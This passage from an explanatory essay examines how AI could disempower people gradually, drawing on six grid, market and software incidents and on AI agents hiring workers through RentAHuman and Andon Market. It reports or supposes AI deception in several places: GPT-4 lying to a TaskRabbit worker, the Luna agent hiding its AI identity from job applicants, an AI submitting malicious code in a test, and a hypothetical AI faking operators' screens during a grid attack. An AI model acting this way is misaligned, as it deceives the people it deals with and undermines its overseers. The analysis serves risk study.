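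Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems may not keep one another in check, because their influence on one another can also spread harm. A company that saves money by replacing workers can spend the savings on lobbying and advertising, get weaker rules and replace more workers. Remedies can also backfire. If the government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people come to rely on that income from a government that no longer depends on their taxes.

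"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people may be comfortable, even rich, but have little say in what happens. If that were permanent, it would be a loss of control. In "absolute disempowerment", AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities, which could end in human extinction.

### Does the process stall if people do the physical work?

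Kulveit and colleagues assume that machines eventually outperform people in almost every role. But if people still did all the physical work, much of the economy would continue to need them. Kulveit and colleagues also graph one possible future, in which wages rise at first as AI takes over tasks, then collapse shortly before AI takes over the last of them.

The rising part of the graph could last a long time. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) works through an example in which computers take over thinking work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. In between, workers receive roughly half of all income. These timelines follow from illustrative assumptions about computing costs, so they aren't a forecast, but they show how the process could stall for decades.

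Historical data also give the optimists some support. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that in the United States and 11 other industrialised countries, more automation would raise wages even as workers' share of total income fell. Well-paid drivers and electricians would still matter as customers and taxpayers.

People could also refuse to work. Borretti writes in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* that people can in effect veto a political order by withdrawing what they contribute. In September 2000, British truck drivers and farmers blocked fuel depots in a protest over taxes, and many petrol stations ran dry within days. An AI that couldn't drive would have no quick way to replace the drivers.

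But an economy can depend on people who have almost no power. Plantations in the American South depended on enslaved workers to grow cotton. Laws restricted those workers' travel and meetings, and several states banned teaching them to read, which made it harder to organise a revolt. Such control can fail, as it did in Haiti, where enslaved people rebelled in 1791 and won independence in 1804. Plantation owners also relied on armed patrols, and an AI without physical control would need people willing to carry these out.

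Workers also lose bargaining power if they are easy to replace. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that if AI pushes office wages down far enough relative to manual wages, office workers may look for manual jobs. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, this shift makes the remaining human tasks less of a bottleneck. Retraining takes time, but eventually more people would be able to replace a striking driver. Workers who follow instructions through an earpiece, as in Cotra's example, would be even easier to replace, and *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) argues that this makes collective action less effective.

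Nottingham points out in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that the more the remaining human work costs, the more a company can save by automating it. A strike may therefore win workers a pay rise this year but also persuade their employer to order robots for the next.

Without people's physical work, the economy, politics and culture would probably stall to different degrees. That work would protect people best in the economy, where a missing driver costs money immediately. It would protect them in politics as long as soldiers and police officers were human, although AI could still watch the public and advise leaders. It would do little to protect them in culture, because AI can write and recommend things without anyone doing physical work.

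Office work could also drift away from human values before AI replaces the people doing it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) expect people to compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with AIs alone. If those teams are more efficient but their human members have a distorted picture of reality, important work may stop reflecting human values while people still do part of it.

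### What a bargain would leave people

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test the hope that AI will treat people well as long as it needs them. In the model, people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its output it could produce without people's cooperation. People need a share x_h of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI.

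An AI that doesn't care about people will give up no more than it gains from working with them. So an arrangement can leave people better off than before only if:

1 − θ > x_h

The share must also be enough to keep people working, but that takes less than x_h in the following example. Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive when people use them, so that people need only a quarter of the resources. A good arrangement is then possible if the AI would lose 40% of its output without people, because 40% is more than 25%, but not if it would lose only 20%.

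People may do badly even when a good arrangement is possible. An AI with very strong bargaining power would give them only enough to keep them working or to match what they would have if cooperation broke down, whichever was better for them. Suppose people keep working if they get a tenth of the resources, and a breakdown would cost them half of what they had before AI. Mohseni's formula for human welfare then gives:

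- before AI: 1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 0.63
- under the arrangement: 1 − e⁻⁰·⁴ ≈ 0.33

People would end up with about half their former welfare, even though the AI would lose 40% of its output without them. The arrangement would keep them alive, so the AI's dependence on people may protect them from extinction better than it protects their power.

Mohseni assumes that an AI's bargaining power grows as it becomes more capable. That is uncertain if the AI relies on people for physical work. If those people went on strike, an AI whose servers would fail within a week might have to settle quickly, though the strikers might run short of food in the same week.

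In the model, workers also need to act together. If an AI can get the same help from several identical groups, the groups undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. A union of all the groups could avoid this, and so could a small group with a rare skill. So a few engineers who knew how to keep a chip factory running might have more power than a much larger group of drivers. Everyone else would then depend on how the engineers used that power.

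### A delivery firm that AI manages

Suppose a delivery firm has 1,000 drivers at 20 depots. AI plans the routes, decides whom to hire, sets the pay for each shift and negotiates contracts with warehouses and garages. People do all the driving and loading. The AI is trying to achieve what the owners want, which is the lowest possible cost for each parcel that arrives on time. This AI has far more control than the AI systems that hire or manage people at RentAHuman and Andon Market.

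A driver who sees that the trailer is overloaded or the road is flooded can still refuse to leave, and the AI can't drive the truck. If all 1,000 drivers stop work, the parcels stop moving that day.

A smaller strike might achieve little. Suppose each of 1,000 drivers could do 10% more work than usual. If 50 drivers at one depot walk out, the other 950 could do the work of 95 more people, so the AI can reroute the parcels and few customers will notice. If 50 drivers at another depot join, the remaining 900 can cover for only 90 of the 100 missing drivers. Any strike by 91 or more drivers will delay some parcels, so the drivers at one depot need help from people at another, whom they may never have met.

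The AI may make such meetings less likely without anyone intending it. It might find that wages rise more slowly at depots where few drivers finish at the same time, and so schedule fewer drivers to finish together. It would only be cutting costs, as in Christiano's first story. The drivers could still talk at petrol stations or on their own phones, unless they relied on the firm's app to find one another.

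Drivers would find it much harder to see why they were doing their work. Each driver would know how much a shift paid but not what the AI had offered someone else for the same shift. They wouldn't see the applicants it rejected, so they wouldn't notice if it gradually stopped hiring people who were likely to complain. They could deliver sealed crates to a new warehouse for months without learning why the firm had changed suppliers or what the customer was building.

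The managers could demand the records, and the owners could go back to human planners, though going back might become expensive. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) worries less about a rebellion than about people rebuilding their work around AI to make it reliable. This firm might redesign its depots and contracts to suit the software, and after a few years it might have no planners who could run them without the software. If its competitors used similar AI, the firm would lose money by changing back alone. A law that applied to every firm would avoid that problem.

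One delivery firm working this way isn't a catastrophe of any grade, but it could become part of a lasting loss of control if most companies did the same and their regulators also relied on AI for information about what was going on. Drivers could still stop deliveries, but they would struggle to work out what to demand.

### Critics and replies

Tom Davidson's main objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025) is that people would still own capital. He accepts that human wages may disappear but argues that the income would then go to these owners. AI could invest their money for them. If AIs did earn wages, a government could tax more than half of that income and give it to people.

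He therefore expects power to end up with a few people. He guesses that a future in which AI is technically aligned but everyone loses power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. Most people might have equally little say in all of these futures, but rule by a few human owners wouldn't be an AI takeover.

David Duvenaud, who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit, doubts that ownership is enough. In an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, he compared people today to English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth from industry. The comparison fits a family with a house and some savings better than the shareholders of an AI company, who already own part of the new industry.

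Duvenaud also worries about people who live on payments from the state. They might have to campaign constantly to keep their income while others argue that the money would do more good elsewhere. In the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*, he discusses how property rights could erode. These concerns are less pressing while people do the physical work, because they still earn wages and can threaten to stop working.

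Another objection is that voters can deal with the problem. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form of company for AI agents, argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect elections to continue, but think politicians may rely on AI to advise them, write laws and explain what the laws mean. Davidson suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests, much like Buterin's loyal personal AI, but he agrees that his objections are much weaker if alignment fails.

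Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the thesis he could. In his version, about 20 leading AI companies compete for customers, who prefer AIs that flatter them. People come to see nothing wrong with AIs spending resources on their own projects. Those who insist on truthful AI use AI less and start fewer companies, so they own a shrinking share of the economy. He found this version more convincing than he had expected.

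Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues portray people as too passive. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the people whose jobs AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.

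Kulveit's team considered revolt, but they expect AI surveillance and automated forces to make it much harder. That argument is weaker while the police are still human. But Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Resistance seems likely, but it might not give people back control.

Handing decisions to AI can have benefits, and any limit on delegation would give up some of them. Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, notes that research since the 1950s has found that statistical predictions can beat human judgement in some fields. Davidson says that refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake.

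Davidson thinks people can wait to respond to gradual problems until they appear, because people will understand them better by then. Mohseni's model gives a reason to act earlier. As one side gets stronger, it has less reason to keep its old promises, so people would get better terms if they negotiated while AI still needed them and they could still stop its development. For example, truck drivers who wanted a say in how their firm used AI would do better to negotiate before the firm could buy driverless trucks. The Hollywood writers went on strike while the studios still needed them to write scripts.

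## Grid attacks, market crashes and software outages as tests of digital harm

People can limit an AI's power by withholding their work, as when truck drivers strike or soldiers refuse an order. They can also limit the harm that computers do by repairing the damage. Six events between 2010 and 2025 show how far harm can spread through software, how long it lasts and what it takes to end it. Human attackers caused the three power-grid incidents and the other three were accidents with ordinary software, so misaligned AI caused none of them.

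| Event | What went wrong | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US flash crash, May 2010 | An automated sale helped set off a collapse in share prices | About half an hour | An automatic pause, after which buyers returned |
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | Old code sent millions of unwanted share orders | 45 minutes | The firm stopped the orders |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Attackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers | Up to six hours | Staff ran the grid by hand |
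| Ukraine, December 2016 | Attackers cut off part of Kyiv | An hour and a quarter | Staff ran the substation by hand |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A faulty update crashed about 8.5 million computers | Hours to about ten days | Technicians repaired machines, often in person |
| Poland, December 2025 | Attackers damaged equipment at more than 30 energy sites | A short outage at one plant | Plant staff and security software |

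### Attacks on power grids in Ukraine and Poland

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers took remote control of the grids of three Ukrainian electricity companies and began disconnecting substations. CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), written for an American programme on industrial security, reports that they disconnected more than 50 substations and had been preparing since May 2014.

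The attackers also tried to slow the repairs. According to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), the attackers wiped computers, ruined the devices that linked control rooms to substations, and flooded one company's call centre with thousands of calls so that customers couldn't report outages. Staff switched to manual operation and restored power within hours, but two months later the companies still couldn't run their grids normally.

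SANS and E-ISAC rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because the outage was short and only a small share of the country's customers lost power. They thought the affected companies would probably rate it as high or critical.

A second attack, in December 2016, hit a substation that supplied part of Kyiv. IBTimes UK's *Ukraine investigates possible cyberattack on power grid in Kiev* reports a loss of 200 megawatts, about a fifth of the city's nighttime use. In Interfax-Ukraine's *Overnight loss of power in parts of Kyiv city, region* (2016), the head of the national grid company said staff switched the equipment to manual control, began restoring power 30 minutes later and finished within an hour and a quarter.

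That attack may have come closer to serious damage than the short outage suggests. The security company Dragos first concluded, in *CRASHOVERRIDE*, that the same malware could black out several places for hours or perhaps a few days, but not for weeks. Dragos researcher Joe Slowik later re-examined the evidence and concluded that the attackers had probably also tried to disable the devices that protect the grid from dangerous surges, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage*. With those devices disabled, engineers who restored power as quickly as they did in 2015 might have wrecked their own equipment. Slowik thought the outage could have lasted months.

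The attempt failed because the attackers made coding errors, and Slowik cautioned that other safeguards might have prevented the damage anyway. But under the attackers' plan, the same kind of fast manual recovery that had worked a year earlier would have caused the damage.

The attack on Poland's energy sector came on 29 December 2025, during freezing weather and snowstorms. CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cybersecurity teams, found in its first account, the *Energy Sector Incident Report*, that at least 30 wind and solar farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating electricity. Even if they had all stopped, the national grid would have stayed stable. Security software blocked the attackers' data-wiping program at a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers.

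The attackers got further at a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. They shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system at around 7 a.m. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* found that staff began the recovery at about 7:30, although the attackers remained in the network until about 10:10. The staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The staff didn't know they were under attack and assumed that one of the contractors doing maintenance that day had made a mistake.

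Physical weapons have done Ukraine's grid far more lasting damage than these cyberattacks did. An engineer can close a circuit breaker that a hacker has opened, but has to replace a destroyed one. Since 2022, Russian missiles and drones have hit substations and large transformers, which are hard to replace, as well as factories that make spare parts.

### The flash crash and Knight Capital

On 6 May 2010, share prices were already falling when a large American investor used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010) valued the contracts at over $4 billion. Bart Chilton was a commissioner at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which investigated the crash with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

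According to the two regulators' joint report, the program made things worse because it was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. As buyers became scarce, high-speed traders passed the same contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the number of trades and made the program sell faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, while the same investor had earlier needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts.

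In the 2010 flash crash, the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points but ended the day down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). IT Brew (2025) cites the regulators' finding that more than 20,000 trades in individual shares took place at prices over 60% away from those of a few minutes before.

The first step in stopping the fall was automatic. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange that traded the contracts, said prices dropped so steeply within half a second that the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose. *The Flash Crash*, an analysis of the trading records, found that investors who wanted to hold the contracts bought them and pushed the price back up. Exchanges later cancelled the most absurd trades.

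The pause worked because buyers had a good reason to return. The companies behind the shares had the same factories and customers at three o'clock as they had at half past two.

The broker Knight Capital had no automatic pause of this kind. On 1 August 2012, it started using new code for handling customers' orders, but a technician had failed to copy the code to one of eight servers. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an old program on that server, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, started running again and kept sending orders it had already filled. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute, and nearly went bankrupt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

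Knight's staff had full access to the machines and a strong reason to stop them, but they didn't understand what was wrong. Before the market opened, the firm's systems sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. During the crisis, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old program on those servers too and made the losses worse.

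### AI systems that trade alike

In *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the concern that many firms might use the same few AI models or train on the same data, and so buy and sell the same things at the same time. In 2010 a single program sold into a falling market. If hundreds of firms' AI systems did so together, there might be too few buyers left for a five-second trading pause to help.

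The committee also considered AI that trades with little supervision. Such a system might learn that it makes more money when markets are in trouble, and then act to cause that trouble. This would be misalignment, because the firm using it would want profits but would presumably reject that way of earning them.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether AI traders would act alike. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee ran a classic laboratory test of herding on language models. The models relied more on their own information than people do and herded less, but instructions to maximise profit could lead them to herd. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated simpler trading programs that learn by trial and error. Those programs learned to act like a cartel without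 communicating, at the expense of other traders.

The experiments suggest that similar behaviour can arise without coordination, though neither shows that AI would cause a crash. This matters for Karnofsky's assumption that AIs would cooperate against people, because trading programs that separately reach the same conclusion could do the same damage as programs that had agreed on it.

Authorities can close an exchange, cancel trades and lend money to banks. These remedies don't require physical repairs, but they depend on accurate records of who owned what. An attacker that corrupted those records and their backups would do more lasting harm than one that made prices fall. Banks might have to stop payments while they worked out their customers' balances, which would affect shops and employers within days.

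### CrowdStrike's faulty update

The most widespread of the six events was an accident. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that it hit 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all those running Windows. But CrowdStrike's customers were mainly large organisations, so airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters all had trouble on the same morning. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over the next several days. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion.

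CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. That protected computers that had not yet installed it, but many of the others crashed each time they started, before they could receive a correction over the internet. Somebody had to go to the machine, start it in a special mode and delete a file. If each repair took 15 minutes, the total would be:

8.5 million machines × ¼ hour ≈ 2.1 million hours

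That is more than a thousand years of full-time work for one technician. The real total was probably lower, because some machines recovered after repeated restarts and some companies could repair theirs remotely. Tens of thousands of organisations worked in parallel, so most machines were running again within a week and nearly all within ten days.

The CrowdStrike outage is the clearest case of harm that spread quickly through software but lasted until people could repair it by hand. A company's own staff could do the repair, though, because CrowdStrike published the instructions the same day and the hardware was undamaged.

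### What made recovery possible

In all three grid attacks and after the CrowdStrike update, people could reach the equipment and had some way to work without the broken software. Ukrainian engineers operated switches by hand, Polish staff reloaded backups, and airline workers wrote out boarding passes. The pattern is weaker in finance, where an automatic pause stopped the flash crash and human intervention at Knight Capital first made the problem worse. Software also blocked the attack on the large Polish heating plant before anything needed repair.

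None of these events came close to mass harm, the mildest of the three grades, let alone lasting loss of control or extinction. A much larger blackout, caused by a storm, also fell short. In February 2021, freezing weather cut power to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses in Texas, some of them for days. That was about 20 times as many customers as in Ukraine in 2015. Texas officially counted 246 deaths from the storm, a terrible toll but a small one by the standard of mass harm. To cause mass harm, an attacker would probably have to keep the power off across a much larger area for weeks, until water pumps, hospitals and food deliveries failed as well.

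These incidents are a poor guide to whether a misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe. CrowdStrike was trying to help its customers when it caused the outage, and nobody set out to cause the flash crash. The grid attackers were hostile, but each time they hit only part of one country's electricity system and stopped within a day, whereas a misaligned AI might keep going.

### An attacker that keeps going

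The attackers were still active when the Polish plant began its recovery, and they could have tried to shut the turbine down again. The obvious defence would then have been to disconnect the plant from outside networks and run it from the inside. Even an AI that was very good at hacking couldn't close a valve on equipment it couldn't reach.

This defence needs workers, and modern grids have few because one control room can operate hundreds of substations. The substations at the Polish wind farms are normally unstaffed. In E&E News, an expert on grid security recalled a time when a utility relied on workers like "Fred", who slept at the substation with his dog and changed a setting when asked. The expert and his colleagues suggested that the most important parts of the grid might need such workers again. Tom Fanning, who then ran the large American utility Southern Company, said that the industry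 could be run manually.

A company can probably do that for a day or two with the engineers it has, but keeping it up for months, with staff working in shifts at every site, would be much harder. When a utility cuts a job because software can do it, it also loses someone who could have done the work when the software failed. The number of essential workers, which Cotra wants someone to track, therefore matters for defence as well as for an AI's survival.

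A patient attacker can also spend months preparing. The Ukrainian attackers had access for six months or more before they cut the power in 2015, and CERT Polska found suspicious activity at the large heating plant as early as March 2025, nine months before the attack. Long preparation gives defenders many chances to notice an intrusion, but in these cases the defenders didn't use those chances in time.

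### Many sites at once

Power companies usually recover from a storm by borrowing crews and spare parts from neighbours. SANS and E-ISAC recommend the same kind of mutual aid after a cyberattack, but it works only if the neighbours are less badly affected.

Suppose a continent has 100 power companies, and each has enough crews to repair 10 substations a day. An attacker damages 500 substations at one company, and all the others send their crews:

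500 ÷ (100 × 10) = half a day, plus travel

If the attacker does the same to every company, nobody has crews to spare:

50,000 ÷ (100 × 10) = 50 days

When the attack is 100 times as large, each customer waits 100 times as long for power. The wait would be even longer if every company ordered the same spare part from the same factory. Fifty days without power in winter could well cause mass harm.

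The human attackers couldn't do anything on that scale. The 2016 attackers tried to disrupt hundreds of devices but reached fewer than they wanted. The attackers in Poland partly automated the damage, but when their program failed on one device, it didn't continue to the next ones in that part of the network. Every site was set up differently, and people took weeks or months to learn each one. An AI running thousands of copies might study thousands of sites at once, so the labour that has kept these attacks small would no longer limit them.

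Differences between sites would still help limit the damage from an attack. Grids use equipment of many ages from many manufacturers, and an attack that works on one device may not work on another. CrowdStrike's update did so much damage because identical software ran on millions of machines. The Polish farms were similarly uniform on a small scale, since many used the same controller models with the manufacturer's default passwords.

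### Control of the crews' communications

Repair crews need to know where to go, what is broken and whether a line is safe to touch. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, say that crews need emergency communications and access to damaged sites, among other things, after an attack on the grid. In 2015, attackers jammed a call centre and cut the links between control rooms and substations. SANS and E-ISAC warned that the next attack might cut communications more directly, and advised utilities to set up a separate communications system.

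Having no information may be less dangerous than having false information. In August 2003, the alarm software failed in a control room in Ohio, and for more than an hour the operators didn't realise that they were losing power lines. They took no action that could have contained the problem, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. That failure was accidental, but an AI that wrote every company's fault reports, like the one in the earlier repair scheduler example, could keep the operators' screens looking normal on purpose. It could also phone a crew in their manager's voice and send them to the wrong town.

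Deception of this kind has limits, because repair crews can see that the power is off and can drive to the substation to look at the switches. Local repairs often need no more than that, and the Polish staff repaired their plant while believing something false about the cause. Restarting a whole grid also requires operators to talk to one another and trust the readings, because they have to bring power stations back in the right order and keep supply and demand balanced at each step. If the safety devices have also been disabled, as the attackers apparently intended in 2016, one mistake could destroy a transformer that takes a year or more to replace.

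To combine all this, an AI would need access to most of a continent's grid operators, malicious software for many kinds of equipment, and control of phone and data networks run by different companies, but it would not need robots. It might add some physical damage by recruiting saboteurs online. An AI with these capabilities could plausibly cause mass harm, though nobody has shown that any attacker could acquire them all.

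A grid attack alone is much less likely to cause a lasting loss of control. Engineers would keep reconnecting the grid by hand, town by town, and the AI couldn't physically stop them. It would also cut power to its own data centres, which would have to run on backup generators until the fuel ran out. Extinction is even less plausible, because billions of people have lived without electricity.

### More flaws than people can fix

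The number of sites an attacker could enter depends partly on how many flaws their software contains, and discoveries of such flaws have surged in 2026. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that the public record had grown by more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. Attackers have continued to exploit about 1.4% of the flaws, so the number they exploit has roughly doubled too.

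A flaw that a defender finds first can make everyone safer, provided that somebody fixes it. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026, according to Krebs on Security, which is more than it had fixed in any full year before. Smaller projects can't keep up at that pace. Anthropic publishes a list of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. When VulnCheck went through it, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in November, it counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that the company had reported to the people responsible:

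217 ÷ (217 + 4,866) ≈ 4%

The true share may be higher, since some maintainers may have fixed a flaw without anyone updating the list. But many of these projects depend on a few volunteers, who have to check each report and make sure the fix doesn't break something else. AI can write fixes too, though maintainers have reason to be careful about accepting code from strangers. In a British government test in July 2026, an AI submitted malicious code to a real project.

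The 2026 figures are consistent with Buterin's view that defenders will win in the long run, but they also show a dangerous period before then, in which AI finds old flaws much faster than people fix them.

That period could be especially long for power stations and substations. Operators are reluctant to update a controller that is running a turbine, and some equipment is so old that the manufacturer no longer supports it. Even when a fix exists, operators may not use it. Some controllers at the Polish wind and solar farms had a feature that checks whether new software is genuine before installing it, but CERT Polska found that nobody had switched it on at any of the farms.

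## RentAHuman and Andon Market, where AI systems hire and manage people

The attackers in Ukraine and Poland could damage only equipment they could reach through a network. For most other physical work, an AI without robots would need people. In a 2023 safety test, OpenAI's GPT-4 told a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit that it had poor eyesight, which persuaded the worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. A researcher operated the site for GPT-4. Two businesses that opened in 2026 let AI systems find workers openly and legally. RentAHuman is a website where AI agents can pay people to run errands, and Andon Market is a San Francisco shop with an AI manager.

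### How an agent hires someone

RentAHuman opened in February 2026. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, describe three ways to post a job there. A person can use the website. A program can use an API, which lets one piece of software send requests to another, or the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. An agent can then hire somebody like this:

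1. The agent posts a listing with a description, a price and the number of people it wants. It can also search workers' profiles by skill, place and hourly rate.
2. People apply, and the agent picks one or more of them.
3. The site holds the payment in escrow, which means that neither side has the money while the work is going on.
4. The worker does the job and sends proof, such as a photo.
5. The agent checks the proof and accepts the work, and the site releases the money.

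No one on the employer's side has to look at any of this. Mehta and Deshkumar found that one automated system had posted seven listings asking workers to phone an organisation and report back in a fixed format so that software could collect the answers.

Checking the work is the hardest part for an employer that can't visit. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 981 listings that were public on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. Removing advertisements and other posts that didn't offer a task left 779. Of these, 48.5% required some action in the physical world, 37.1% asked for a photo as proof, 26.6% asked for a video, and 30.9% asked for proof of the worker's identity.

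These demands may give an employer a worker's name, face and location, while the worker may not know whether the employer is a person. But a photo can be old or fake, and YeckehZaare studied only what the listings asked for, so nobody knows how often the proof was genuine.

### Who posts the jobs

On 20 February, Mehta and Deshkumar collected all 303 listings then open to the public. Software had posted 99 of them (32.7%) through the API or the Model Context Protocol. Some of these may not have come from an AI acting alone, because a person can write a simple program to post jobs or approve everything an agent does. The count could also miss some AI postings, since an agent that operates a web browser looks like a human visitor.

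Some accounts did behave like machines, including one that posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart. The site labeled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came from software. By the end of May, 72 of YeckehZaare's 779 listings had an "agent" or "bot" label, but those 72 came from only 20 displayed names, and the labels don't show who controlled the task.

Two people separately judged whether each February listing was a security risk. Their agreement was 0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. They sorted the abusive listings into six classes: account fraud, impersonation, gathering information about places or people, fake social media activity, getting past login checks, and abuse of referral rewards.

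Much of this is ordinary online fraud on a new site. Mehta and Deshkumar found direct evidence of people using the site for abuse, but only suggestive evidence of an agent doing something its user hadn't approved. The site had no screening at the time. Seven simple screening rules would have caught 51 of the abusive listings with one false alarm, though a careful poster could get around them by rewording a listing.

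### Half a million workers and few finished jobs

Within two weeks of opening, the site reported 539,000 registered workers. The 303 listings offered 12,049 places between them, because one listing can ask for hundreds of people:

539,000 workers ÷ 12,049 places ≈ 45 workers per place

Mehta and Deshkumar report that only 0.8% of those places were filled, although the 295 filled places they count elsewhere would make it 2.4%. About two thirds of the 295 belonged to nine listings, mostly campaigns to get more followers or comments on social media. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no filled places.

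One of the researchers tried a job that involved following an Instagram page and sending a screenshot as part of the application. Nobody accepted the application or paid for the work, so the poster got a follower for free. Escrow protects workers only after they are hired, so it doesn't help when an employer gets what it wants from the applicants.

By late May, posters had cancelled 404 of the 779 listings. YeckehZaare cautions that a cancelled listing isn't necessarily a failed job. Still, demand seems to have been weak, both on this site and on two competitors, one of which had a single listing and the other none.

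A few listings are closer to what an AI would need from people. An account called "Clawdia" wanted somebody in Barcelona to deliver an item to a particular person at an exact time. One called "Claude" offered $10 for a geotagged photo of a glacier. Another, which wrote "I need a body," offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and received 31 applications. These accounts posted through the Model Context Protocol, but anyone can choose a name like "Claude", and a listing doesn't show that anyone did the job.

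The site is therefore better evidence that people will sign up than that they will finish the work, since registering takes a few minutes and involves no commitment. But the typical listing drew 29 applications, so an agent with money to pay for a small, harmless errand would probably find someone willing to do it.

### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Market offers evidence about steadier work. Its owner, Andon Labs, tests AI agents by having them run real businesses, starting with vending machines. In an early test, the AI's instructions, which Anthropic published, said that people at Andon Labs would restock the machine for an hourly fee. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reported that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. By June 2026, co-founder Lukas Petersson was far more positive, doubting that a person could run the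 vending machine much better (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, 2026).

*The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs took a three-year lease, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna is built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and works through email, a phone line and the shop's security cameras. It chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural.

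The shop opened on 1 April, according to Pirate Wires (2026). Andon Labs said in a post quoted by blooloop that Luna had advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and chosen whom to hire. Luna didn't tell some applicants that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. SFist (2026) reports that Luna also failed to schedule anyone to work on opening day.

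Luna described its own job in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a reply to sceptics written 13 days after the opening. It gave examples of stock orders and schedule changes that no person had approved beforehand. When a checkout tool broke, it had to ask "the Board", its name for the people it reports to. Luna wrote this account for the shop's website, so it may overstate how independent Luna was.

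Andon Market's home page goes further and calls the shop "AI-owned", which isn't true in law. The founders signed the lease, funded the bank account and gave Luna a debit card, according to the Retail Owners Institute. Andon Labs is also the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay. The work is divided roughly like this:

| Part of the business | What Luna does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
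| Premises and money | Spends from the account | Sign the lease, open and fund the account |
| Staff | Advertises, interviews, chooses | Employ the workers and guarantee their pay |
| Daily trade | Orders stock, sets prices and shifts | Open the shop, fill shelves, serve customers |
| Broken tools | Reports the fault | Repair it |
| Dismissal | Recommends it, after prompting | Review the decision and carry it out |

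The shop has lost money. The founders told Good Morning America that rent was about $7,500 a month and that Luna had spent around $15,000 on stock but made $2,000 in sales. By August the balance had fallen to $61,186, according to LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026). That drop of about $39,000 is only slightly more than five months' rent, so either sales improved or the balance leaves out some costs, such as wages. In September, the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which links to an SFGATE article, said that the shop had no customers.

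### The worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts

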